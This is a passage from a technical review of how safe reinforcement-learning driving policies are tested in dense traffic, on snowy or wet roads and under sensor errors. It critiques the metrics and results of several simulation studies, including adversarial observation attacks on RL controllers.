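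Simulated drivers who react avoid these problems, but the results then depend on how those drivers behave. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out 15 metres in front of a car travelling at 10 m/s. A simulated driver who brakes instantly at 7 m/s² stops after 7 metres. A person who takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard needs 17 metres, and hits the ego vehicle. A policy trained among drivers who react instantly can learn to force its way in and still have a low collision rate.

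None of these studies tests the same policy in both kinds of traffic, so we can't tell from them how large either error is. A tester could run one policy in both and record how hard other vehicles had to brake for the ego vehicle and how many collisions came from behind.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya do not name the driver model that controls their reactive traffic. The original human drives, when replayed, had an average cost of 0.16 per scene on the Waymo data and 0.07 on nuPlan. If few of those drivers really crashed or left the road, some of that cost comes from the reconstruction and would also raise a learned policy's cost.

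### Predicting violations in recorded city scenes

The study tested whether a constrained policy drives better when it receives a forecast of coming violations. A second neural network learns to make this forecast from earlier drives. If a car hits something at step 80, the training process labels its state at step 70 as ten steps from a violation. The network estimates the probability that the next violation will fall in each two-step interval of the next 60 steps. The policy receives these probabilities along with its normal observation.

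Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-PID, OnCRPO and P3O with and without the predictor, for 3.84 million steps each and with four random seeds. TRPO-PID adjusts its Lagrange multiplier with the faster method that Stooke and colleagues proposed. OnCRPO lowers cost when the policy exceeds the cost limit and raises reward otherwise, and P3O adds a penalty for exceeding the limit to PPO. Each policy then drove the 1,000 validation scenes from the dataset it had trained on. The table shows results without the predictor before each arrow and with it after.

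| Algorithm | Waymo: cost | Waymo: reached goal | nuPlan: cost | nuPlan: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

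The predictor mostly helped on the Waymo scenes. On nuPlan, it more than doubled the cost of TRPO-PID and OnCRPO, and OnCRPO also reached its goal less often. Only P3O improved on both cost and goal completion in both datasets. A car can reach its goal without driving safely. CPO without the predictor reached the goal in 88% of Waymo scenes and left the road in 16%, so it did both in at least 4%. Keswani and Bhattacharyya do not state the cost limit they set, so readers cannot tell which policies met it.

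The paper's claims of statistical significance also need care. The tests compare scores scene by scene, which shows whether two trained policies differ but not whether another training run would give the same result. Some effect sizes look too large. Under the stated formula, a rise in success from 81% to 90% over 1,000 paired scenes can give an effect size of at most about 0.3, but the paper reports 0.85. The calculation may have counted only scenes in which the two policies had different outcomes.

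To test transfer, they ran each policy on the other dataset without further training. The arrows again compare results without and with the predictor.

| Algorithm | nuPlan to Waymo: cost | nuPlan to Waymo: route completion | Waymo to nuPlan: cost | Waymo to nuPlan: route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.12 → 2.63 | 0.75 → 0.55 | 2.13 → 0.86 | 0.85 → 0.91 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.49 → 1.45 | 0.73 → 0.37 | 2.85 → 1.61 | 0.74 → 0.52 |
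| TRPO-PID | 2.95 → 5.43 | 0.21 → 0.62 | 9.70 → 3.25 | 0.57 → 0.59 |
| OnCRPO | 7.61 → 3.81 | 0.67 → 0.54 | 2.50 → 4.56 | 0.64 → 0.97 |
| P3O | 2.22 → 2.68 | 0.69 → 0.82 | 3.23 → 1.79 | 0.89 → 0.50 |

When P3O moved from Waymo to nuPlan, the predictor cut its cost by 45%, but the car covered much less of its route. Dividing cost by route completion gives 3.63 without the predictor and 3.58 with it, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from driving less. When PPO-Lagrangian moved from nuPlan to Waymo, its cost fell by 58%, but by only 18% after the same correction. Keswani and Bhattacharyya still recommend PPO-Lagrangian with the predictor for safety-critical use because its cost fell consistently. The correction is rough because route completion varies widely between scenes. Even the replayed human drivers, who always reached the goal, averaged a route completion of only 0.82 on Waymo.

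Across both tables, the predictor lowered cost and raised the rate of reaching the goal together in only 6 of 20 comparisons.

Policies trained on Waymo generally transferred better to the other dataset. CPO trained on Waymo had a lower cost on nuPlan than CPO trained on nuPlan itself (2.13 against 3.26) and reached the goal equally often. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that the Waymo scenes are more diverse, with more vehicles (85 on average against 52), longer routes and more intersections. But the nuPlan scenes contain more pedestrians (22 on average against 12). Because the datasets differ in several ways, the comparison can't show which difference made training on Waymo more useful.

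The predictor's benefit was clearest when the simulated laser readings contained random errors, in tests on 500 Waymo scenes per noise level. CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at fairly low noise, but stayed below 3 with the predictor. An error of 1% of the measuring range is half a metre, and 10% is 5 metres. Independent random errors are a poor model of fog or rain, which distort readings systematically.

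### Learning from rare dangerous moments

Even in busy traffic, most moments are harmless. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) found that the cost in their recorded city scenes was close to zero nearly all the time, with occasional spikes. A policy that learns from randomly chosen past moments therefore rarely trains on the high-cost ones.

They changed the sampling to pick stored moments more often when the policy's networks predicted them badly. For example, if 10 of 10,000 stored moments have a prediction error of 5 and the rest have 0.05, random sampling picks one of the ten 0.1% of the time, while sampling in proportion to the error picks one 9% of the time.

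Their cost is the probability of a collision multiplied by its expected harm, and they compared a version that counts harm to everyone with one that counts only harm to the ego vehicle. The difference matters most for people outside cars. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 90 kg cyclist at a relative speed of 10 m/s, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 m/s and the car's by about 0.6 m/s, so a cost that counts only harm to the ego vehicle gives the policy little incentive to avoid the collision.

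Li and Okhrin trained on 1,300 Waymo scenes in MetaDrive and tested on 75 others. With the strictest of three cost limits, the average risk to others was 0.071 for the policy that counted harm to everyone, 0.165 for the same policy without the changed sampling, and 0.398 for a policy trained without a risk cost. Counting harm to everyone also led to a lower risk to the ego vehicle than the selfish cost did (0.029 against 0.041). Li and Okhrin write that tighter limits reduced risk under both costs, but under the selfish cost the risk to others rose from 0.119 to 0.157, then fell to 0.099 as the limit tightened.

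In one test scene, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with congested oncoming traffic. The policy without a risk cost tries to overtake through a narrow gap, while the full method stays behind the cyclist until the scene ends, which seems sensible. The main results include neither route completion nor delay, so they do not show how much of the lower risk comes from slower driving.

### Variables to control

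In a test of dense traffic, the following variables need explicit values.

| Variable | Values in these studies | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and pedestrians per scene | Averages of 52 to 85 vehicles and 12 to 22 pedestrians (Keswani and Bhattacharyya); 30 to 120 of each (Haritz and colleagues) | Length or area of road they share |
| Gap sizes | Arrival probability of 0.5 or 0.8 per second (Hu and colleagues); a tailgater at 1 metre (Lian and colleagues) | Time gaps at the point where paths cross |
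| Junction type | Junctions with and without lights, and a roundabout (Hu and colleagues) | Who has priority, and results for each manoeuvre |
| Share of cyclists | One cyclist in every drive (Lian and colleagues) | Speeds, positions and whether they obey signals |
| Occlusion | Random buildings (Haritz and colleagues); none (Lian and colleagues) | Distance at which a hidden person becomes visible |

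Results for each manoeuvre matter because an average can hide a weakness. In Lian and colleagues' test, PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in 92% of left turns but only 66% of right turns.

The tester also has to state how many road users the policy can observe. Li and Okhrin give their policy data on the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists. If a tester raises the number of pedestrians from 4 to 20, the street becomes more dangerous, but the policy still receives data on only four of them. A higher collision rate could then come from the limited observation as well as from poor decisions. Retraining the policy with more observation slots and repeating the test would help to separate the two causes.

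## Slippery and damaged roads

In the city examples above, a car brakes at 7 m/s², which is possible on dry asphalt. On snow, the same car may manage only 2 m/s². With less grip, a car needs more distance to stop and must take bends more slowly, so a policy or shield that is safe on a dry street may let the car crash there in winter. Rain and snow also hide other road users, but the tests below mainly concern grip.

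### Braking and cornering

The friction coefficient μ is the largest force a tyre can exert along the road, divided by the load on the tyre. On a level road the load on all four tyres is the car's weight, mg, so the largest braking force is μmg and the strongest deceleration is μg, where g is 9.81 m/s². A car that brakes this hard from speed v stops in a distance of

v² / (2μg)

A car braking from 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs about 12 metres to stop on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of μ = 0.8, and about 49 metres on snow with μ = 0.2. Half a second of reaction time adds 7 metres to each distance.

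Grip also limits speed in a bend. A car that follows a bend of radius r accelerates sideways at v²/r, and the tyres can supply at most μg, so

v² ≤ μgr

On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the maximum cornering speed is 71 km/h at a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.8 and 36 km/h at μ = 0.2. A car that approaches the bend on snow (μ = 0.2) at 50 km/h has to start braking at least 24 metres before it, so the policy needs information about the snow before the car reaches that point.

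Braking and steering draw on the same grip. Wang, Yuan and Sun (2024), in *Learning Autonomous Race Driving with Action Mapping Reinforcement Learning*, and Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, both describe this limit with a friction circle:

√(aₓ² + a_y²) ≤ μg

Here aₓ is the acceleration or braking along the car's direction of travel and a_y is the sideways acceleration. At 32 km/h in the 50-metre bend, the car needs a sideways acceleration of 1.6 m/s². On snow this leaves 1.1 m/s² for braking, little more than half of what the car could manage on a straight road, while on dry asphalt it leaves 7.7 of the 7.8 m/s² available on a straight road.

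### A safe-distance rule on snow

The shield that Yan and colleagues tested on the highway assumes braking of 6 m/s². For a car travelling at 10 m/s with a reaction time of 0.125 seconds, it requires a gap of 9.6 metres to a stationary obstacle. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the car needs 26.7 metres to stop. If it starts to react 9.6 metres away, it hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h.

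The rule works much better behind a moving car, because the safe gap allows for the distance the car in front covers while braking. If both cars travel at the same speed and have the same grip, their braking distances cancel on any surface. The safe gap is then just the reaction distance, which is 1.25 metres at 10 m/s. A test in which the policy follows a car through steady traffic may therefore show no harm from a wrong friction value.

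If the car in front travels at 5 m/s, the safe gap grows from 7.5 metres under the original assumption to 20.4 metres on snow. A cyclist crossing the road has no braking distance along it to subtract, so the car needs the full 26.7 metres. The cancellation also fails if the car in front has better tyres. With μ = 0.3 for the car in front and 0.2 for the follower, both at 10 m/s, the safe gap is 9.7 metres. A test of a shield on snow needs stationary, slower and crossing obstacles, because the error appears with those.

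### Wet pictures and dry tyres

A driving simulator draws the scene with one program and calculates the car's motion with another, so the image can show rain and puddles while the car still has the grip of a dry road. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ten simulators and lists only its own as setting tyre friction from the weather. CARLA is among the other nine. It also has no snow surface, so Yang and colleagues laid a snow texture over the road and lowered the tyre friction separately. The heavy-rain tests in CARLA that Delavari and colleagues describe may have changed only the camera images, unless the researchers also lowered the friction. A tester can check a simulator by braking fully from 50 km/h in each kind of weather. If the stopping distance is the same in rain and sunshine, the simulated rain does not affect friction.

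Friction has no effect in some simulators because the car can't skid. Many of these use a kinematic bicycle model, in which only the steering angle and wheelbase determine the turning radius. With a wheelbase of 2.6 metres and a steering angle of 10°, the radius is 14.7 metres at any speed. The simulated car can make this turn at 50 km/h, which requires a sideways acceleration of 13 m/s². A real car would need a friction coefficient of μ = 1.3 to do the same, which is more than an ordinary dry road supplies.

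Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of this simplification. They trained one policy with a bicycle model and another with a car model that includes wheels, suspension and tyre contact, then tested each policy in both models. The road was dry, and the test used 624 vehicles in 64 scenes not used in training.

| Car model in training | Car model in test | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
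| Bicycle | Bicycle | 100.0% | 3.4% |
| Bicycle | Wheels and suspension | 47.3% | 14.7% |
| Wheels and suspension | Wheels and suspension | 80.1% | 4.6% |
| Wheels and suspension | Bicycle | 99.5% | 48.2% |

The policy trained with the bicycle model reached its goal less than half the time when tested on a car that could slide. Zhu and colleagues describe the reverse transfer, from a car that could slide to the bicycle model, as 99.5% successful, but nearly half of those vehicles collided. The test continues after a crash, so a vehicle can hit another and still count as reaching its goal.

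### Setting the grip

The simplest test sets one friction coefficient for the whole road. Even this is easy to get wrong, because tyres and ground can each have their own value. SceneFactory uses the lower of the two, so a tyre value of 1.1 on ground with a value of 1.0 results in a coefficient of 1.0.

Real roads also have icy patches, which SceneFactory cannot represent. Zhu and colleagues mention that these could be added by dividing the ground into pieces with different friction, or by changing the tyres' friction whenever the car enters a marked area. Both methods change the grip during the drive, so they can also test adaptability.

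If the tester changes friction wheel by wheel, the left wheels can be on ice while the right wheels are on asphalt. When a 1,500 kg car brakes fully with μ = 0.1 on the left and 0.8 on the right, the left wheels brake with about 740 newtons and the right wheels with about 5,900, and the difference turns the car towards the dry side. A uniform road with μ = 0.45 would give the same total braking force without turning the car. The racing simulator that Wang and colleagues built merges the wheels on each axle into one, so it can't apply different friction to the left and right sides.

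Labels such as "wet" and "snow" mean different things in different studies. Yang and colleagues tested dry, wet and snowy roads, and Zhu and colleagues tested dry and wet roads. Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie (2025) tested snowy roads in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*. The braking distances below are calculated with the formula above.

| Study | Label | μ | Braking distance from 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
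| Zhu and colleagues | Moderately wet | 0.86 | 11 m |
| Yang and colleagues | Dry | 0.8 | 12 m |
| Aghdasian and colleagues | Snow, in training | 0.6 | 16 m |
| Aghdasian and colleagues | Snow, in testing | 0.5 | 20 m |
| Yang and colleagues | Wet | 0.4 | 25 m |
| Yang and colleagues | Snow | 0.2 | 49 m |
| Zhu and colleagues | Hard rain | 0.001 | About 10 km |

One study's wet road has more grip than another's dry road, and one study's snow has more grip than another's rain. A result for "snow" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports the friction coefficient, μ.

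### Does it help a policy to know the grip?

Zhu and colleagues compared two policies trained with PPO, without a cost limit or a shield. The friction-aware policy's observations included the depth of water on the road and the type of asphalt, and 10% of its training worlds were wet. The friction-blind policy trained only on dry asphalt. Both then drove the 64 held-out scenes.

| Road | Policy | Reached goal | Collided | Average peak DRAC (m/s²) |
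|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Friction-aware | 77.2% | 5.1% | 37.1 |
| Dry | Friction-blind | 77.9% | 6.3% | 50.2 |
| Moderately wet | Friction-aware | 77.9% | 5.9% | 27.8 |
| Moderately wet | Friction-blind | 78.0% | 6.3% | 58.7 |
| Hard rain | Friction-aware | 8.2% | 0.6% | 0.93 |
| Hard rain | Friction-blind | 8.0% | 1.0% | 0.99 |

On the wet road, the two policies reached their goals almost equally often and had similar collision rates. They differed much more in DRAC, the braking a car would need to avoid hitting the road user ahead. Zhu and colleagues took each vehicle's highest DRAC and averaged these values.

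With μ = 0.86, no car can brake harder than about 8.4 m/s², so no car could achieve the averages of 27.8 and 58.7 m/s². DRAC gets this high when the gap is tiny. A car closing at 2 m/s on another car 5 centimetres away has a DRAC of 40 m/s², though a collision at that speed would be minor. A few extreme moments can also raise the average sharply. If 600 vehicles have a peak of 3 m/s² and 24 have a peak of 1,000 m/s², the average is 41 m/s². And because vehicles keep driving after a crash, some peaks may come from cars that are already touching or have just separated.

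Zhu and colleagues interpret the lower average DRAC as a sign that the friction-aware policy brakes more gently. But DRAC measures the braking needed to avoid a collision, not how hard the car actually braked, so the lower average could come from larger gaps or fewer near-contacts. They also write that the policies do not differ on dry road, although the friction-blind policy already has a 35% higher value there. The share of vehicles whose DRAC exceeded 8.4 m/s² would be more useful, because it measures how often braking alone could no longer prevent a collision.

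Hard rain produced the lowest DRAC and collision rates, but fewer than one vehicle in ten reached its goal. With a friction coefficient of μ = 0.001, a car that starts from rest can cover at most about 12 metres in a 50-second episode. The danger scores are low because the cars can barely accelerate, so this condition can't distinguish a careful policy from a careless one. A useful test would include a range of μ values between 0.001 and 0.86.

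It is also unclear whether grip varied while the friction-aware policy was being trained. One part of the paper states that the friction of each vehicle's tyres varies between worlds, but another states that all worlds share the same ground friction and that the difference appears only in the policy's observations. If the second description is right, the training worlds labelled wet had the same grip as the dry ones. In their conclusion, Zhu and colleagues call the comparison a negative result and attribute it to too little wet-road training and a coarse measure of success.

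### Filters that enforce the grip limit

A designer can instead put a filter between the policy and the car to keep commands within the friction limit. Wang and colleagues did this for a simulated racing car. Before training, they calculated a table of the strongest permissible commands for 200 speeds, 200 steering angles and 200 combinations of steering with braking or acceleration. If the policy's command exceeds the limit in the table, the filter reduces it to that limit while keeping the same ratio of steering to braking or acceleration.

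When the car was trained with TD3, a standard RL algorithm, an average of 252 episodes ended because it exceeded the friction limit. A safety layer that had learned an approximate version of the limit reduced this to 123, and the calculated table reduced it to zero. The table also cut the best lap time from 47.3 to 36.9 seconds, because the policy no longer had to stay well below the limit to avoid penalties.

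The zero depends on the table having the right friction value, and in these tests the same vehicle model produced both the table and the car's motion. Wang and colleagues also lowered the limit from 1.15g to 1.0g without retraining, and the policy drove a series of corners more slowly and stayed within the new limit. That change lowers cornering speeds by about 7%, whereas snow with μ = 0.2 would lower them by 58%. The researchers warn that the policy may not finish a lap if the limit is much lower. A policy that has learned to brake late for dry corners reaches snowy corners too fast for any permissible command to keep the car on the track.

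Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, studied deliberate drifting, in which the rear tyres are at their friction limit and the driver controls the car while it slides. This skill could help on a slippery road. The policy proposes the curvature the car should follow and estimates the friction. A predictive safety filter simulates ten steps ahead and makes the smallest change to the curvature that keeps the car within 1.5 metres of its path. A separate controller then calculates the steering and drive force.

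The average sideways error was 26% lower with the filter than without it, but the filter did not guarantee safety. Early in training, it corrected the policy heavily, yet errors still reached 5 metres from the path, the limit at which an episode ended. The filter's forecast assumes that the car's speed and rotation stay constant and has no friction term, so it cannot predict that the tyres will lose grip. The filter also does not check the policy's friction estimate.

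Zhou and colleagues tested the trained policy on three new tracks that differed in curvature but not in grip. Its typical sideways error rose from 0.13 metres to between 0.26 and 0.39 metres. They showed that a filter can make a policy more accurate while the car slides, but they didn't test whether the policy can handle a road more slippery than the one it trained on.

### Wrong and right friction on snow

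Yang and colleagues tested what happens when a safety limit assumes the wrong grip. Their system uses a model predictive controller rather than RL. Twenty times a second, the controller plans a short series of steering and braking commands and carries out the first. Limits on braking, steering and following distance restrict its choices much as a shield would restrict an RL policy's. Every two seconds, a model uses images to classify the road as dry, wet or snowy, and a table converts the result into the friction coefficient μ.

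The snow test used an urban route at 40, 50 and 60 km/h and a faster route at 70, 80 and 90 km/h, with three runs at each speed and no vehicle ahead. The base controller had none of the safety limits. A second controller had them but always assumed dry asphalt, while the adaptive controller used the friction of the reported surface.

| Controller | μ it assumed | Runs completed | Average distance from lane centre | Smallest distance to lane edge, averaged over runs |
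|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No safety limits | 6 of 18 | 0.06 m | −0.07 m |
| Fixed limits | 0.8 | 6 of 18 | 0.05 m | −0.14 m |
| Adaptive limits | 0.2 | 18 of 18 | 0.20 m | 0.18 m |

Safety limits based on dry asphalt did not help the controller stay in its lane. With or without these fixed limits, it completed the route at the lowest speed on each map and slid out of the lane at every higher speed. The 18 runs therefore amount to six situations. The two non-adaptive controllers handled two of them, and the adaptive controller handled all six. When a vehicle ahead braked hard on snow, the base controller succeeded in 1 of 18 runs, the one with fixed limits in 9, and the one with adaptive limits in all 18. Adapting only the friction value was also enough to succeed in all 18.

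The adaptive controller succeeded by slowing down before bends. It averaged 44.0 km/h on snow across all six speeds, a quarter less than the 58.8 km/h it averaged on dry road. Yang and colleagues call the loss of speed modest because the other controllers averaged 48.7 km/h on snow, but these averages include only successful runs, and the other controllers' successful runs were all at 40 and 70 km/h.

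The test was also easy for the image model. It classified the surface correctly in 99.4% of test images, but these came from the same simulator as its training images, and the table contained the simulator's own friction value for snow. The model had no category for ice. If a real road had μ = 0.1 and the model classified it as snow, the car would need 98 metres to stop from 50 km/h, twice the distance the system had allowed for.

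### Runs that end early

The controllers that failed most often also appear to have kept closest to the centre of the lane. Yang and colleagues attribute this to each run ending when the car leaves the lane, which means the failing controllers are scored mostly on the easy stretch before the slide. The adaptive controller is scored on the whole route, including bends the others never reached.

Suppose two cars both average 5 centimetres from the centre over the first 300 metres. One then slides off and scores 0.05 metres. The other completes the remaining 700 metres with an average error of 25 centimetres and scores 0.19 metres. The second car has the higher average error, even though it was just as accurate over the first 300 metres and finished the course.

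A tester can avoid this error by giving the completion rate first and comparing accuracy only over a stretch that every car completed. Reporting the smallest distance to the lane edge also helps, because the value is negative for any car that left the lane, however well it drove before. Failures per kilometre account for the different distances driven. On snow, the base controller had 1.67 failures per kilometre and the adaptive controller had none.

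The same effect can distort the cost in safe RL. Suppose a near miss and a crash each have a cost of 1, and a crash ends the episode. A car that has five near misses and finishes the route has a total cost of 5, while one that crashes at the first bend has a cost of 1. With a cost limit of 3, a Lagrangian method would accept the second policy but increase the penalty on cost for the first. A designer can prevent this by setting the cost of a crash higher than the total cost of all the near misses possible in a full drive.

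The same caution applies to the snow study by Aghdasian and colleagues. They trained lane-keeping policies in CARLA with μ = 0.6, drew artificial snowflakes into the images and randomly removed lane markings. To teach the policy to keep its lane despite disturbances, they mixed its commands during training with those of an adversary, a second network meant to make the car perform badly. The car's command was 90% the policy's and 10% the adversary's. For example, if the policy steered at 0.20 and the adversary at −1, the car steered at 0.08. The policy had no cost limit or shield.

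On 50 random routes with μ = 0.5, the typical sideways error was 0.42 metres for a standard RL algorithm and 0.34 metres with the adversary added. It was 0.27 and 0.23 metres for two new methods that also used memory or a network that learns which parts of the image matter. Runs ended at a crash or a lane change, but the results include no completion rate, so a policy that slid off at the first difficult bend could have a low error.

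The change in grip was also small. Lowering the friction coefficient μ from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces the highest possible speed in a bend by 9%, which would hardly affect a slow car. At 30 km/h, a bend with a 50-metre radius requires a μ of only 0.14. Aghdasian and colleagues do not report speeds, so it is unclear whether the cars ever came near the limit of their grip. They also drove a small robot car over oil patches after further training on real driving data. It followed its path more steadily with the better of the two new methods, but they did not report measurements of the error or the grip.

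### Standing water, potholes and roadworks

A tyre hydroplanes when it meets deep water too fast, riding up on the water and losing contact with the road. SceneFactory calculates friction from the depth of the water. On ordinary asphalt at 50 km/h, the friction coefficient μ falls from 1.1 when dry to 0.96 under 0.3 mm of water, 0.86 under 0.5 mm, and almost nothing under 1 mm. The simulator calculates friction once, for 50 km/h, and uses that value for the whole drive, so a simulated car, unlike a real one, cannot regain grip by slowing down for a puddle. Zhu and colleagues have not checked the friction values against measured braking. Winter and wet-weather trials with real cars could provide that check.

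None of these five studies includes potholes or roadworks. SceneFactory also flattens the recorded roads, which removes both hills and bumps. On a 10% downhill slope with a friction coefficient of 0.2, gravity cancels half of the braking, so the stopping distance from 50 km/h is about 99 metres, twice the distance on a flat road.

To simulate a pothole, a tester needs to model uneven ground and a car with separate wheels and suspension. A wheel over the hole carries little load, so it can hardly brake or steer until it lands again. At 50 km/h a wheel crosses a half-metre hole in 0.036 seconds, about the time between two decisions of a policy that acts 30 times a second, so the policy has to detect the hole beforehand and choose whether to brake, drive through it or swerve. If the designer penalises hitting a pothole as much as hitting a car, training gives the policy no incentive to hit the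 pothole rather than swerve into the oncoming lane.

Roadworks can block a lane with cones, add temporary markings that contradict the old ones and put workers beside the traffic. Randomly removing markings, as in the snow study, reproduces only a small part of this. The tester also has to decide what route information the policy receives. The policies that Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained observe the next ten points of their route. If those points still run through the closed lane, they direct the car into the cones. If the tester moves them to the open lane, the policy only has to follow a route that already avoids the cones. Testing both versions would show whether the policy responds to the cones or only follows the route.

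## Bad visibility and sensor errors

In most of the tests so far, the simulator gave the policy the true position of every nearby road user. In a real car, a perception system has to turn camera, lidar and radar data into a list of road users and lane positions, and the policy acts on that list.

Bad weather and poor light cause errors in the system's list of what is around the car. Darkness or glare can hide a pedestrian from the camera, so the list leaves that person out. In fog, the system may detect another car only once it is close. Raindrops and snowflakes reflect lidar beams, which can produce wrong distances or objects that do not exist. Snow also covers lane markings, so the system may misplace the edge of the lane.

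Cost depends on what actually happens, so a collision adds the same cost whether or not the policy detected the other road user. A policy that stays within its cost limit when given true positions can therefore exceed it when it has to rely on sensor readings.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s², the car stops after 14 metres, 6 metres short of the pedestrian. If fog delays detection by 0.5 seconds, the car travels 7 metres before it brakes. It then has only 13 metres left and hits the pedestrian at about 13 km/h. A shield that relies on the same list of detected objects can't prevent this, because the pedestrian is missing from the list for that half second.

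### Three ways to test for sensor errors

| Test | What it captures | What stays unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors added to the policy's inputs | Small inaccuracies in distance and speed | Errors change at every step, and road users do not vanish |
| Rendered weather with a full perception system | Missed objects, and errors that last for many frames | Simulated fog and rain may affect the sensors differently from real weather |
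| Worst-case errors within a bound | Weaknesses that random errors rarely expose | Errors combine against the policy as no weather would, yet a small bound rules out a missed pedestrian |

Random errors are the easiest to add, and Keswani and Bhattacharyya used them in their noise test. But independent errors tend to cancel out. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and processes 20 frames a second, the chance of missing the pedestrian for half a second, or ten frames in a row, is 1 in 10 billion. In fog, the cause of the first miss is still there in the next frame, so a half-second gap is far more likely.

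*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares random errors with errors calculated to cause unsafe driving, using a small robot car on an indoor track. The car's PPO-Lagrangian policy received 130 numbers, most of them a compressed version of the camera image, and the researchers shifted each number by at most 0.1. The car stayed on the track in all 5 runs with random shifts, but left it in 17 of 19 runs with the calculated ones. The researchers changed the numbers after the image had been compressed, so the experiment doesn't show whether glare or rain could produce the same shifts.

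Rendered weather produces errors through the perception system only if the policy depends on that system. In the snow study by Aghdasian and colleagues, one method removes snowflakes from the image and then estimates the centre line of the lane, while the other feeds the image straight into the policy. Both policies also receive the car's distance and angle from the lane centre as separate inputs. If the simulator supplies the true values, the car can keep its lane without detecting any markings, so hiding them tests very little.

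### Errors chosen to cause harm

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, set out the worst-case test for safe RL. They define an attacker as a function ν that replaces the true state s with a false observation ν(s). The attacker can represent a hostile person or an ordinary faulty sensor. The policy chooses its action from ν(s), but the car still moves from its true state s. The false observation must stay within a bound ε:

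‖ν(s) − s‖ ≤ ε

In the experiments, this means no number in the observation may change by more than ε. If distances are in metres and ε = 0.5, a car 10 metres ahead can appear anywhere from 9.5 to 10.5 metres away.

Write π∘ν for the policy π when it acts on false observations. With C for expected cost and J for expected reward, Liu and colleagues measure an attack by

effectiveness = C(π∘ν) − C(π)

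stealthiness = J(π∘ν) − J(π)

An attack is effective if it raises cost, and stealthy if it does not lower reward. The maximum-cost attacker chooses the false observations that maximise the cost C(π∘ν). The maximum-reward attacker chooses those that maximise the reward J(π∘ν), which seems harmless because this is also a goal of training.

False observations that raise the reward of the best policy are dangerous because they also push its cost over the limit. In safe RL, the best policy already earns the highest reward possible within the cost limit, so any policy with a higher reward must break that limit. For example, if gaps in traffic look slightly longer than they are, a car turning left will accept gaps it would otherwise refuse. It waits less and arrives sooner, so someone who monitors only travel times would see an improvement while the risk of a collision rises.

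Liu and colleagues also prove that the best policy reaches its cost limit whenever breaking the limit would earn more reward. Suppose a cautious policy earns 60 with 0.02 collisions per drive, a bold one earns 80 with 0.10, and the limit is 0.05. Using the bold policy in a random 37.5% of drives and the cautious one in the rest raises the average reward to 67.5, but it also raises the average collisions per drive to 0.05, so any further collisions caused by sensor errors would break the limit.

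An attack that lowers reward may do less harm. One older method looks for the false observation that most changes the policy's choice of action. It lowered the robots' rewards but often did not raise their costs, possibly because it kept them away from risky areas.

### Training under attack

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to let the attacker alter the observations during training runs. They use those runs to update the policy with the usual Lagrangian method, then update the attacker to match. They start with a small bound ε and increase it gradually, because a strong attacker at the start could stop the policy from learning anything.

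In theory, a policy that meets its cost limit under the maximum-cost attacker meets it under every error within the bound. But in practice the attacker uses learned estimates of future cost to search for harmful observations, so it can miss the worst ones.

The experiments used simulated robots without traffic. In the Run task, the robot earns reward for speed and incurs cost when it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. The table gives results for a car-like robot with ε = 0.05, averaged over five training runs. Each cost entry lists the cost without an attack, under the maximum-cost attack and under the maximum-reward attack. The rewards were measured without an attack.

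| Training method | Run: reward | Run: cost | Circle: reward | Circle: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 561 | 0.2 / 184 / 184 | 447 | 1.3 / 39 / 89 |
| With random errors | 557 | 0 / 184 / 184 | 430 | 0.1 / 71 / 95 |
| With a penalty for reacting to small errors | 534 | 0 / 14 / 12 | 436 | 0.3 / 126 / 94 |
| Under the maximum-cost attack | 506 | 0 / 0 / 0.02 | 270 | 0 / 1.4 / 9.0 |
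| Under the maximum-reward attack | 498 | 0 / 0.02 / 0.04 | 275 | 0 / 2.2 / 1.7 |

Training with random errors gave no protection against either attack. Training under attack brought the cost close to zero in the Run task and below 10 in the Circle task. It also reduced the reward by about 10% in Run and 40% in Circle, so some of the protection may come from more cautious driving.

The maximum-reward attack was sometimes easy to notice. It raised the undefended policy's reward in four of six combinations of robot and task, but in the Circle task it cut the car's reward from 447 to 296 and a drone's from 707 to 122. Anyone monitoring performance would have seen these drops.

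### What later studies added

Liu and colleagues' attackers choose each false observation separately. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker with RL and rewarded it only for collisions, so it could learn a series of small errors that together cause a crash. They tested it in SUMO on a left turn across oncoming traffic, where the driving policy observes its own speed and heading and the six nearest vehicles. The table shows the share of drives that reached the target lane without a collision.

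| Policy | No errors | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a Lagrangian constraint | 100% | 98.5% | 16.8% | 4.8% |
| Earlier method trained under attack | 98.5% | 97.4% | 57.3% | 68.2% |
| New method trained under attack | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% |

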